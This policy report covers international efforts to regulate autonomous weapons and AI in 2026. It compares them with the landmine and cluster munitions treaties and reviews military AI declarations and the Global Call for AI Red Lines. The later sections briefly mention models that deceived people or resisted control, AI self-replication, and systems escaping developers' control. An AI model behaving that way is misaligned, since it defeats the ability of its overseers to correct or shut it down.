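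Frederico Meyer, the ambassador of Brazil, which had co-sponsored the one-year plan, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." The harm from delay is real but hard to measure. Løvold cites reports of civilian deaths in Ukraine linked to autonomous weapons. The Associated Press's account, carried by ABC News, was more cautious. According to activists, it said, drones able to strike targets on their own have been used in a few places, but armies have not yet deployed them widely. If that is right, the next two years matter a great deal, because a government gives up a weapon more readily before its army relies on it.

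Some critics concluded that the CCW itself has failed. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thought the outcome "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework". Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons would now have to do so elsewhere. The convention's record supports them. Its last protocol, from 2003, mainly requires states to clear up unexploded munitions after a war. The Guardian's observation that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons for thirty years is therefore roughly right, if it means rules on which weapons an army may use.

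One route begins inside the convention. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties can call a conference, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out in August. The 98 states would be more than enough to call one, if those merely open to a treaty were also willing to defy Russia and the United States. But Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same way states adopted the convention itself, which was by consensus, so opponents could attend and claim a veto there too.

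Treaty supporters could avoid the veto by moving negotiations out of the CCW, as earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions did, but the new mandate makes this less likely in the short term. Governments that held back in New York during the last mandate now have a reason to wait until 2028. In the meantime, the states that most want a treaty could start preparing another forum. This would also give them more leverage in Geneva, because Russia and the United States would then have something to lose by blocking a protocol.

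## Landmines and cluster munitions: treaty deadlines that were met

Governments have twice given up on getting a ban through the CCW, negotiated one elsewhere and finished by the date they had set. Canada led the effort that produced the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and Norway led the one that produced the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. These efforts are the obvious models for states that want to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, although both groups concluded their treaties without the largest military powers, and several of Russia's neighbours withdrew from one or both treaties in 2025 and 2026.

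### Landmines: fourteen months

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person touches it or comes close. On 3 May 1996 the CCW's first Review Conference ended with an amended protocol, which required these mines to be detectable and mostly confined long-lived ones to marked and monitored areas. More than 40 states already wanted a total ban, but Maslen and Herby, who were both in the ICRC delegation to the later treaty talks, recall in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) that the protocol was widely thought to be the strictest agreement possible at the time.

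Canada invited the pro-ban states to a strategy conference in Ottawa that October. They agreed to work for a ban "at the earliest possible date", according to Maresca (2009). The Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then closed the meeting by asking all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a ban treaty. The ICRC, the UN Secretary-General and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of civil society groups, immediately supported the date. The date surprised the governments attending, and only about 50 governments worldwide had publicly endorsed a total ban.

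Austria circulated a draft treaty within weeks. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none for a ban "as soon as possible", without repeating Canada's date. The Assembly's later resolutions on autonomous weapons also omitted the 2026 target, but in 1996 a government was already organising talks to meet the deadline. Austria, Germany and Belgium each hosted a meeting in the first half of 1997. The negotiating conference opened in Oslo on 1 September and finished in less than the three weeks allotted.

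According to Human Rights Watch (2011), 89 states adopted the treaty text in Oslo, and most campaigners hoped for signatures from all 89 at best. In October the ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize, and in December 122 states signed. The treaty entered into force in March 1999.

### Cluster munitions: from Lebanon to Dublin

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters bomblets, sometimes hundreds, over a wide area. Those that fail to explode can kill people years later, much as landmines do. Israel fired about four million bomblets into southern Lebanon in July and August 2006, and as many as a million failed to explode. These are UN figures from The Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*, a history of government policy by researchers who work for campaigners.

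The CCW's third Review Conference met that November. Twenty-six states asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW* puts the number at 27 and reports that the United States blocked the mandate with British support. On 17 November, the last day of the conference, Norway announced that it would start negotiations outside the convention.

Forty-nine states attended the Oslo Conference on Cluster Munitions in February 2007, and all but Japan, Poland and Romania endorsed the *Oslo Declaration* (2007), Swissinfo reported. It committed them to "conclude by 2008 a legally binding international instrument". "By 2008" is as ambiguous as "by 2026", but the Arms Control Association, in *Cluster Munitions*, took it to mean the end of 2008, and states acted accordingly.

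The declaration was also vague about what to ban. It covered cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", and The Monitor describes the ambiguity as intentional. A government that hoped to keep its newer cluster munitions could join without first winning an exemption for them.

Several governments wanted the cluster munitions treaty to exempt bomblets that destroy themselves if they fail to explode on impact, and they had to justify the exemption. At a conference in Vienna in December 2007, researchers presented a study of one such bomblet, the M85, which Israel had used in Lebanon, and refuted the claim that it was 99% reliable. Two months later in Wellington, the states seeking exemptions complained that the organisers had ignored their views. The organisers put these states' proposals in a separate compendium and sent the draft treaty unchanged to the final negotiations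 in Dublin.

Eighteen months before the Dublin conference, Britain helped the United States block negotiations on cluster munitions in the CCW. Britain, France and Germany then changed their positions substantially just before or during the conference. On 30 May 2008, 107 states adopted a treaty that banned cluster munitions as a category, though its definition excluded some munitions with a few bomblets that detect individual targets.

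| Step | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Disappointment in the CCW | Weak amended protocol, 3 May 1996 | No negotiating mandate, 17 November 2006 |
| Date for a treaty | Set on 5 October 1996 for the end of 1997 | Set on 23 February 2007 for 2008 |
| Declaration required for full participation | Brussels, June 1997, 97 states | Wellington, February 2008, 82 states at first |
| Adoption of the text | Oslo, September 1997, 89 states | Dublin, May 2008, 107 states |
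| Signing | Ottawa, December 1997, 122 states | Oslo, December 2008; 96 states had signed by April 2009 |
| Time from setting the date to signing | 14 months | 21 months |

### The rival protocol in Geneva

The CCW parties kept discussing cluster munitions after Norway took the issue outside the convention. The United States reversed its position in 2007 and asked for a negotiating mandate, and that November the parties agreed to "negotiate a proposal". An article in Disarmament Diplomacy argues that even this weak mandate would have been unlikely without pressure from the Oslo talks. In the Monitor's view, states opposed to any ban wanted the CCW as an alternative, "if only for public relations and diplomatic cover".

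Little happened there until 2010, when a new chair, Jesus Domingo of the Philippines, proposed banning certain cluster munitions made before 1980. The fourth Review Conference failed to agree on a protocol in November 2011. This time, supporters of a ban used the consensus rule to block a weaker agreement. Many of the states that refused the protocol supported the new treaty, and objected that the protocol would have given legal cover to newer munitions they had just outlawed.

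### Why the dates held

Canada and Norway controlled much of what their deadlines depended on. Axworthy could offer governments a place and a time to sign. Norway recruited a core group of Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru, later joined by the Holy See, and most of the group's members hosted a conference. Each conference gave the drafters a reason to revise the treaty text. Guterres and Spoljaric had no such series of meetings to support their 2026 deadline.

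The organisers also decided who could block progress. In 1997 a state could take full part in the Oslo negotiations only if it had supported the Brussels Declaration, which set a comprehensive ban as the goal. Everyone else attended as an observer without a vote. The Wellington Declaration served the same purpose in 2008. Full participants could still argue for exceptions, but they had already accepted that there should be a treaty. In the early hours of 21 November 2026, CCW delegates were still arguing about whether there should be one.

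The Oslo rules allowed a two-thirds majority to settle an issue if consensus failed. The Dublin rules favoured the organisers even more, because a state needed the support of two-thirds of the participants to change the draft. Nobody called a vote in Dublin, but delegations with few allies knew they would lose one.

According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), President Bill Clinton was an early champion of a ban. In Oslo in 1997, US negotiators wanted exceptions for the Korean peninsula and for anti-personnel mines packaged with other weapons, and they were dissatisfied with the transition period under discussion. The other participants refused the exceptions, and the United States did not sign. Under the CCW's rules, it could have held up the treaty until it got the exceptions.

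The negotiators had a full draft almost from the start, and a ban without exceptions takes less drafting than a set of detailed limits. They also avoided a long argument about inspections, although some states wanted an elaborate verification system like those in disarmament treaties. The ICRC wanted as much verification as possible but urged states not to delay the ban over it. It argued that states had largely respected earlier bans that had no verification.

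But good procedure was not enough to persuade governments to give up a weapon. Maslen and Herby credit political will and the media attention after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines and died the day before the Oslo conference opened. Civil society groups had spent years documenting civilian casualties, and many armies had concluded that they could manage without these weapons. Some states did make a sacrifice, and 42 parties to the cluster munitions treaty have since destroyed 1.49 million of the weapons, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). The governments that valued these weapons most stayed away, which also made the deadline much easier to meet.

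### What the holdouts did

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas have joined neither treaty. Supporters of the bans argue that such states changed their behaviour anyway because the weapons had become shameful. Human Rights Watch (2025) considers this stigma the cluster munitions treaty's greatest achievement.

Rutherford (1999), in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*, compares the landmine treaty with an older precedent, the 1899 ban on dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body. States adopted both by majority vote without the support of many major powers. Maslen and Herby note that two of the leading powers voted against the 1899 ban, yet the vast majority of states came to observe it.

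American practice on landmines is the best modern evidence. Abramson writes that the United States did not use the mines the treaty bans, apart from one incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and produced no new ones. It also transferred none until 2024, when President Joe Biden agreed to send some to Ukraine. The treaty does not fully explain this restraint, because the United States had stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. But a norm against the mines probably made it easier for later presidents to keep the restrictions.

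In a memo on 2 December 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded Biden's 2022 restrictions on landmines. The new policy allows US forces to use landmines anywhere in the world, and combatant commanders decide when to deploy types that deactivate after a time.

The evidence on cluster munitions is weaker. Eighteen countries have stopped making them, and according to UN News (2025) all but Argentina are now parties to the treaty. The ban has therefore done little to end production among states that reject it. Another 18 countries still make the weapons or reserve the right to, and none of them is a party. Israel announced in 2020 that its last manufacturer had stopped, then resumed production under a contract with the US Department of Defense. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a planned delivery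 of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions.

The treaties have been much more effective among their members than among other states. Human Rights Watch (2026) found no confirmed use of cluster munitions since 2008 by any party to the treaty banning them, while Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Myanmar and Thailand, all outside the treaty, used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Ninety-four countries have destroyed more than 55 million landmines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

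### The withdrawals

Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so. Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia left the landmine treaty that December. Finland and Poland followed in early 2026, and Poland's exit took effect on 20 February. All five cited the threat from Russia, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again.

These states could leave the landmine treaty with only six months' notice because they were at peace. A state at war cannot leave until the conflict ends. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was "suspending" the treaty instead, and the other parties replied that the treaty does not permit this. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Ukraine has been using mines.

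The landmine treaty still has 162 parties, partly because Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined as the others were leaving. But the withdrawals show the weakness of a ban that a country's main potential enemy has not accepted. Finland could do without mines while it thought a Russian invasion unlikely. When that changed, it was still bound by a ban that did not bind Russia. An autonomous weapons treaty without Russia would put Russia's neighbours in the same position from the start.

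### A treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW

In some ways treaty supporters are better placed than Canada was on landmines or Norway was on cluster munitions. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support in November 2026, nearly twice the number that publicly backed a landmine ban when Axworthy set the date and almost four times the number that asked for a cluster munitions mandate in 2006. Supporters also have three years of draft texts.

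Some of the states seeking a treaty on autonomous weapons also have experience hosting such negotiations. Of the seven that proposed a protocol within a year, Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand had belonged to Norway's core group on cluster munitions, and Belgium had hosted the conference that produced the Brussels Declaration on landmines. Peru, which drafted the two-year plan, had also been in the core group.

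Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty lack a government willing to set a date. Norway made its announcement on cluster munitions the day the CCW talks failed. By early December 2026, no government appears to have made a similar offer or publicly said it was considering one. Even Løvold, who wants states to act outside the CCW, named none that planned to. If a host came forward early in 2027 and talks matched the pace of those on landmines and cluster munitions, states could sign a treaty between spring and late 2028, about when the GGE's new mandate ends.

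Campaigners against cluster munitions could photograph unexploded bomblets in Lebanese fields, but it will be much harder to show that a drone killed someone without a human decision, because the wreckage may look the same either way.

The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would suit this route best. Its wording about a person's "presence, proximity or contact" matches the landmine treaty's description of what sets off a mine. Negotiators could draft it in a few lines without settling every question about sensor networks. But it would prohibit drones that target infantry, which armies facing Russia may want even more than they want mines.

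NATO members would also ask whether they could still fight alongside the United States. The same concern nearly divided the cluster munitions talks, and the final treaty lets its members join military operations with states that have not signed. Negotiators could copy that clause, but allies could then still rely on American autonomous weapons.

Even an unfinished process outside the CCW might help the CCW talks in Geneva. In 2007 the United States dropped its opposition to a CCW mandate on cluster munitions only after Norway had started talks outside the convention. Treaty supporters would have to expect a weak rival text from the CCW, like the cluster munitions protocol that failed there in 2011.

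### AI red lines

This route fits AI less well, because the landmine treaty did some good each time a state joined. Canada destroyed 92,551 mines in 1997, and those mines could no longer hurt anyone, regardless of what Russia did. But if a hundred countries with no leading AI developer agreed never to build a dangerous kind of system, no laboratory would have to change its plans. The harm from AI may also be less local than the harm from a minefield, since a system that escaped its developers' control could cause damage in countries that had signed the ban.

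The landmine treaty reaches private companies by requiring each party to prevent and punish violations by anyone under its jurisdiction, so a manufacturer in a member state cannot legally make mines. The same duty in an AI treaty would bind the leading developers only if the United States and China joined. If a conference admitted states as voting members only after they had accepted its goal, both countries might well be absent.

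Some red lines depend less on those two countries. Any government can forbid its own police to use certain kinds of AI surveillance, or its own army to field weapons that select human targets, wherever the software comes from. A treaty among willing states could therefore restrict how their governments use AI much sooner than it could restrict what companies develop. A ban on AI authority over nuclear launches is an exception, since it would matter only if nuclear-armed states joined.

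The advice to agree on a ban first and work out verification later is also riskier for AI than for landmines. Landmines leave craters and casualties, so civil society groups could monitor the treaty without official inspectors. A company that trained a prohibited model inside its own data centre might leave no evidence visible to outsiders.

A government that wanted to host talks on AI could still follow Norway's approach of setting a date first, agreeing in general terms to prohibit unacceptable harm, and working out the definition over the following meetings. It would find it harder to lead by example, as Norway did when it suspended its use of cluster munitions five months before inviting other states to ban them. Most countries likely to host talks on AI have no comparable system to give up.

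## Voluntary declarations on military AI

The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions are binding on their members, but the largest military powers have not joined them. For military AI, governments have instead written declarations that create no legal obligations, in the hope that those powers would accept them. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit declaration in 2023, but neither endorsed the third, in February 2026.

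Military AI includes autonomous weapons, but also software that analyses surveillance images, plans supplies or recommends targets to an officer. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that American forces used one such system, Maven, to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. Software of this kind falls outside the CCW talks if a person still approves each attack, even if that person relies on it heavily.

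### From The Hague to A Coruña

The Netherlands started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. Governments, companies and researchers attend. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* explains that the organisers have not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

About sixty governments endorsed the "call to action" from The Hague. It invited them to continue the discussion and to develop national frameworks and principles for military AI, a request that almost any written policy could satisfy.

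The Seoul summit of September 2024 drew nearly 100 countries, and more than 60, including the United States but not China, endorsed its "Blueprint for Action". The blueprint was more specific than the earlier text and called for "human control and involvement" in all actions concerning nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later, China's president accepted a narrower promise on the same subject, so the nuclear clause may not explain China's refusal.

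The organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026 and held it in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration on the day.

| Text | Endorsers | United States | China | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | Develop national policies and keep talking |
| US-led Political Declaration, November 2023 | Nearly 60 by late 2024 | Yes | No | Apply a list of safeguards within the armed forces |
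| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No | Follow more detailed principles, including human control in nuclear matters |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, later 45 | No | No | Follow 20 principles on responsibility, command, testing and training |

*US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026) reports that governments affirmed in the A Coruña text that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons and that there should be clear chains of command. They also supported risk assessments, robust testing and proper training, and encouraged one another to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". That qualification lets each government decide how much to disclose.

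Some delegates cited strained relations between the United States and its European allies as a reason for the poor result. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma". Each government might prefer that everyone restrain military AI, but it fears being the only one to do so. A voluntary declaration does little to reduce this fear, because nobody can check whether a rival is keeping its promise.

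The Spanish foreign ministry's list of endorsers, published with REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has grown to 45 since the summit. That is roughly a quarter fewer than in Seoul, compared with about two-fifths fewer on the day of the summit.

The list also includes countries whose conduct matters. Britain, France and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, Türkiye exports armed drones, and Ukraine is using AI in a war. Türkiye insisted in September that the GGE's report on autonomous weapons created no new obligations, and it evidently found a declaration without legal force easier to accept. But roughly two-thirds of the endorsers are European, only four are African, and the United States, China, India and Israel did not endorse the declaration. Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand did not endorse it either, even though they were among the seven states that wanted a protocol on autonomous weapons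 within a year.

### The American Political Declaration

The United States launched its own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at the summit in The Hague and published the final version in November 2023. The endorsing states pledged to review the legality of military AI, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, and train the people who operate it. They also pledged to test each system for a clearly defined purpose, reduce unintended bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways.

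These commitments were more practical than the call to action from The Hague, and an army could start carrying them out at once. They also resembled the Pentagon's existing policies, so the United States gave up little. The main benefit was that other armed forces, especially allied ones, would adopt similar safeguards. Nearly sixty states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

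The first version, from February 2023, also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version left this out. Countries without nuclear weapons could hardly have carried out such a promise, though dropping it also removed the declaration's firmest limit on what AI may do.

The United States, which recruited the declaration's members and organised its meetings, has since suspended this work, even though, as Just Security notes, the declaration had gained considerable support among like-minded states. The text still exists, and no government had to repeal anything or give notice for the work to stop.

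American policy has also moved away from the declaration's cautious approach. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on speeding up military AI that called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to its use. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, quotes the memo as evidence that the great powers are abandoning restraint. The memo alone does not show that the Pentagon has dropped legal reviews or testing. Both could survive as ordinary military procedure, since armies have their own reasons to avoid weapons that malfunction. But other governments can no longer rely on the United States to promote these practices.

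### The nuclear pledge by Biden and Xi

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is much narrower than any of the summit texts, since it lists no principles and covers only one decision. But it came from the two countries that lead in AI, both of which have nuclear weapons, and China had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint two months earlier.

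The promise was easy for both presidents to make, because neither had an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. It also does not address most of the risk. If an AI system misidentifies satellite data as showing approaching missiles, and a president with a few minutes to respond orders a launch, the pledge has not been broken because a human made the decision. The Seoul wording goes further because it covers all actions concerning nuclear weapons, which would include much of the work that informs the decision.

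In December 2025, the UN General Assembly tried to extend the principle of human control to all the networks through which governments command their nuclear forces, including any that use AI. The resolution demanding this passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, six of the nine nuclear-armed states, voted against it.

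The American vote did not necessarily repudiate the Lima pledge. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use, and Britain and France have not renounced that promise. They may have objected to the resolution's much wider scope, or to other countries making demands about their nuclear forces. A government can intend to keep a human in charge of launching missiles and still want AI to help run its communications.

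Neither the US nor China appears to have explicitly reaffirmed the nuclear pledge since Donald Trump returned to office. The closest they have come is an agreement between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two presidents agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, gives only Bessent's account and does not mention nuclear weapons.

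The Shenzhen agreement would cover a nuclear strike, since that is a major military operation, and in that respect it is broader than the Lima pledge. But being "involved" in a decision is a weaker requirement than controlling it. A person who presses a button when a computer recommends an attack is involved, even with no time to question the recommendation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work in practice.

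China has used similar language about AI in general. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), China said in its account of the presidents' September talks that AI should remain under human control and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse. This makes Bessent's account more believable but does not confirm the agreement on military operations.

The two governments also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The leaders of the United States, China and Russia agreed in Shenzhen to pursue a dialogue on nuclear risks, China's foreign ministry said in EconoTimes' *Trump, Putin and Xi Commit to Nuclear-Risk Dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026). A working hotline could help more in a false alarm than a statement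 about human control, because officials could ask whether an attack was real before responding.

Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement on 20 November, the final day of the CCW Review Conference. In Geneva that week, the United States was opposing a mandate for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible, since the United States was willing to tell one rival that humans should take part in major military decisions but not to let 127 other states help turn such a principle into law.

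### The General Assembly and the June exchange

The Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two summits, brought military AI to the UN General Assembly in 2024. Their first resolution, which the United States voted for, asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on uses of military AI other than autonomous weapons. 31 states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues suggest that states may have less developed positions on the broader subject of military AI.

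In his June 2025 report, António Guterres recommended a dedicated UN process open to all states. The report also recorded a complaint that initiatives outside the UN, such as REAIM and the Political Declaration, could fragment discussion of the subject and undermine more inclusive efforts, though they were useful.

The second resolution, in December 2025, took a small step towards such a process by arranging three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States now voted against it, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. American diplomats argued that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI, the Arms Control Association reports. The United States did not attend the exchanges, held on 15–17 June 2026.

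The states that did attend discussed targeting software and systems that recommend courses of action to commanders. Many participants warned that these systems speed up decisions and leave people less time to exercise judgement, which could cause unnecessary civilian deaths or unintended escalation. The responses they considered ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information, and included a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus on any of these, Klare writes, but largely agreed that further consultations would be useful.

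Most states wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. China supported a new process and criticised the United States, which was absent, for weak oversight of American AI companies. Russia adamantly opposed binding measures but said it could accept a consensus-based dialogue that included all the major powers. It called the REAIM summits "destructive", complaining that a narrow group of countries was trying to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else.

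Russia proposed holding the dialogue in the UN Disarmament Commission, an advisory body that works by consensus. The proposal was awkward, perhaps deliberately, because the United States had already opposed putting emerging technologies on the commission's agenda in 2026, and that opposition prevented the commission from meeting formally.

Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to join a new working group. If the group only wrote recommendations, the rule would do less damage than it does in the CCW. But the CCW talks show how much other states may have to concede to get the two countries to attend. The United States has also objected to the UN's role, so it might stay away whatever the voting rules are.

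### What voluntary promises can do

Declarations are quick to produce. The first REAIM summit lasted two days and ended with an agreed text, while the GGE needed three years to draft its elements of an instrument. Declarations can also cover intelligence analysis, logistics and other uses outside the expected scope of a weapons treaty. Governments can begin to change their practice without waiting for ratification or for every state to agree.

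The strongest part of this case concerns shared practices, such as testing software and training its operators, which make a country's own forces safer even if its enemies don't adopt them. If a rival refuses to follow, a government therefore has less reason to abandon these practices than to abandon a promise to forgo a useful weapon, since keeping that promise would put it at a direct disadvantage.

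It is hard to tell whether the declarations have changed anyone's practice, because they require no public reports that outsiders could compare, and many of the endorsing armies probably tested their systems and trained their operators before endorsing. The number of endorsers is a much better measure of diplomatic support than of conduct.

By that measure, support has shrunk as the summit texts have become more concrete. Both leading AI powers supported the first text, which contained almost no commitments, but neither supported the third, which contained more. The change of government in Washington also contributed, so the A Coruña text might have won American support two years earlier. But a promise that depends on a friendly administration offers little protection once that administration is replaced. The General Assembly votes show a different pattern mainly because they involve smaller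 commitments. The 167 states could support a three-day meeting without accepting any limits on their armed forces.

Hiebert argues that middle powers should nevertheless develop a code of conduct and preserve it until the military powers see its value. This is a reasonable use of a smaller coalition, especially one that includes several major arms producers. The coalition would be more persuasive if its members published what they had changed. They could do so in April 2027, when Kenya hosts the next summit in Nairobi. The 45 governments that accepted the A Coruña principles would learn more from comparing how they have applied them than from the organisers trying to bring the United States and China back with a vaguer text.

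## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and its end-of-2026 deadline

The declarations on military AI apply only to armed forces. The organisers of the Global Call want prohibitions that would also bind companies, police forces and other civilian users. On 22 September 2025, they asked governments to agree on these prohibitions by the end of 2026. Two of the organisers, CeSIA and The Future Society, have since prioritised a narrower demand, for a limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

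### The signatories

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly's meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. The launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By mid-2026 the call's website listed over 300 individuals, over 90 organisations and eleven former heads of state and ministers.

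Some signatories hold senior positions at companies that the red lines would restrict, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* points out that the companies' chief executives did not sign. Chinese signatories include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the AI developer Z.ai. The campaign therefore has supporters in both leading AI countries, but none of them can commit either government.

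### Possible red lines

The organisers want scientists and diplomats to work out the red lines, and do not endorse a particular list. They give two kinds of examples: prohibited uses of AI and prohibited behaviours of AI systems.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post promoting the campaign on the OECD's AI policy site, uses surveillance to explain the difference between banning a use of AI and banning a behaviour. A ban on the use would stop a police force from running AI surveillance of public streets, even if the software is capable of it. A ban on the behaviour would require the developer to build an AI agent that refuses to track the neighbours even when its owner asks it to guard the house.

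For many of their examples, the organisers cite an existing commitment.

| Possible red line | Commitment the organisers cite | Its force |
|---|---|---|
| AI authority over nuclear launches | The US-Chinese statement of 2024 | A political promise by two governments |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics | All 193 member states adopted it, but it is not binding |
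| AI that helps people make biological or chemical weapons | The conventions banning those weapons | Binding on states, but their drafters did not have AI models in mind |
| AI that copies or significantly improves itself without human authorisation | A 2024 statement by Chinese, American and other scientists | No government has signed it |
| AI that people cannot shut down at once after losing control of it | The Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018 | Experts and civil society groups support it |

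Governments have endorsed the precedents for banning particular uses of AI, but the precedents for banning behaviours that are new with AI, such as self-replication, come from scientists and campaigners. The organisers also cite the leading companies' safety policies. OpenAI, for example, has said it would halt further development of a model with a critical level of skill at cyberattacks until it had specified adequate safeguards. But each company sets its own thresholds and can change them.

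### A treaty or a political agreement

The signatories urge governments to "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026, and to ensure that the red lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". In the press release, the organisers warned of the dangers of having no "binding international rules". The post on the OECD's site, however, describes the 2026 goal as an "international political agreement".

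Enforcing red lines would take years longer than agreeing on them. Heads of government could reach a political agreement at a single summit by promising, for instance, never to let AI launch nuclear weapons, without settling who would verify compliance. The organisers think enforcement would require a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced AI systems, and an international body to verify compliance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Even if governments had agreed on the treaty text in 2026, they would still have had to ratify it, pass domestic laws and hire inspectors.

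The organisers' own timetable was more modest than the text their signatories endorsed, and would only have started negotiations by the end of 2026. They suggested that either the General Assembly could take up a resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could issue a ministerial statement launching treaty talks.

A loosely worded demand attracts more signatures, and Norway used one to recruit states to its cluster munitions talks. But Norway left open only which weapons to ban and was clear that the treaty would be binding. The Global Call specifies neither the prohibitions nor the legal form, so a government that wanted to meet the deadline would first have had to settle both.

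### Why 2026

The organisers chose 2026 because, they argued, waiting longer would leave less room to intervene as the technology advanced. They pointed to models that had deceived people or resisted control, and to companies that rated their newest models a medium or high risk for biological misuse. They also expected AI to become superhuman at programming, which would speed up AI research. They cited a forecast that AI systems might be able to copy themselves and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027.

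These are reasons to hurry, but they don't show that governments could finish in fifteen months. The 2026 target for autonomous weapons coincided with a Review Conference and the end of the GGE's mandate, whereas no intergovernmental body had to deliver anything on AI red lines that year.

The Global Call's organisers hoped to use meetings that were already scheduled. Countries in the Hiroshima AI process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI, could promote red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS. States could endorse a first set at the AI summit in India in February 2026, building on companies' promises at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to set risk thresholds. A new UN scientific panel could publish a brief on which red lines were clear and verifiable, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance could include the results of a worldwide consultation in an outcome document in July. Canada and Norway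 had hosted or arranged the meetings that led to their treaties, but the Global Call's organisers had to persuade others to put red lines on the agenda at every step.

### New Delhi, Évian and Geneva

Guterres told the India summit that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries", as UN India (2026) reported. The campaign held a workshop in Delhi during the summit. The organisers mention the workshop in their account of progress since the launch, written before the July meeting in Geneva, but they mention no endorsement of red lines by the governments at the summit. There was probably none, since the organisers would be unlikely to omit it.

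The G7 leaders came closer to one item on the campaign's list when they met at Évian, France, in June. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that they promised coordinated measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. But their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, through which the organisers had hoped to promote the wider idea of red lines.

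The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6–7 July, was the first international forum on AI to bring together all 193 UN member states. Guterres opened it by complaining of an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion of AI.

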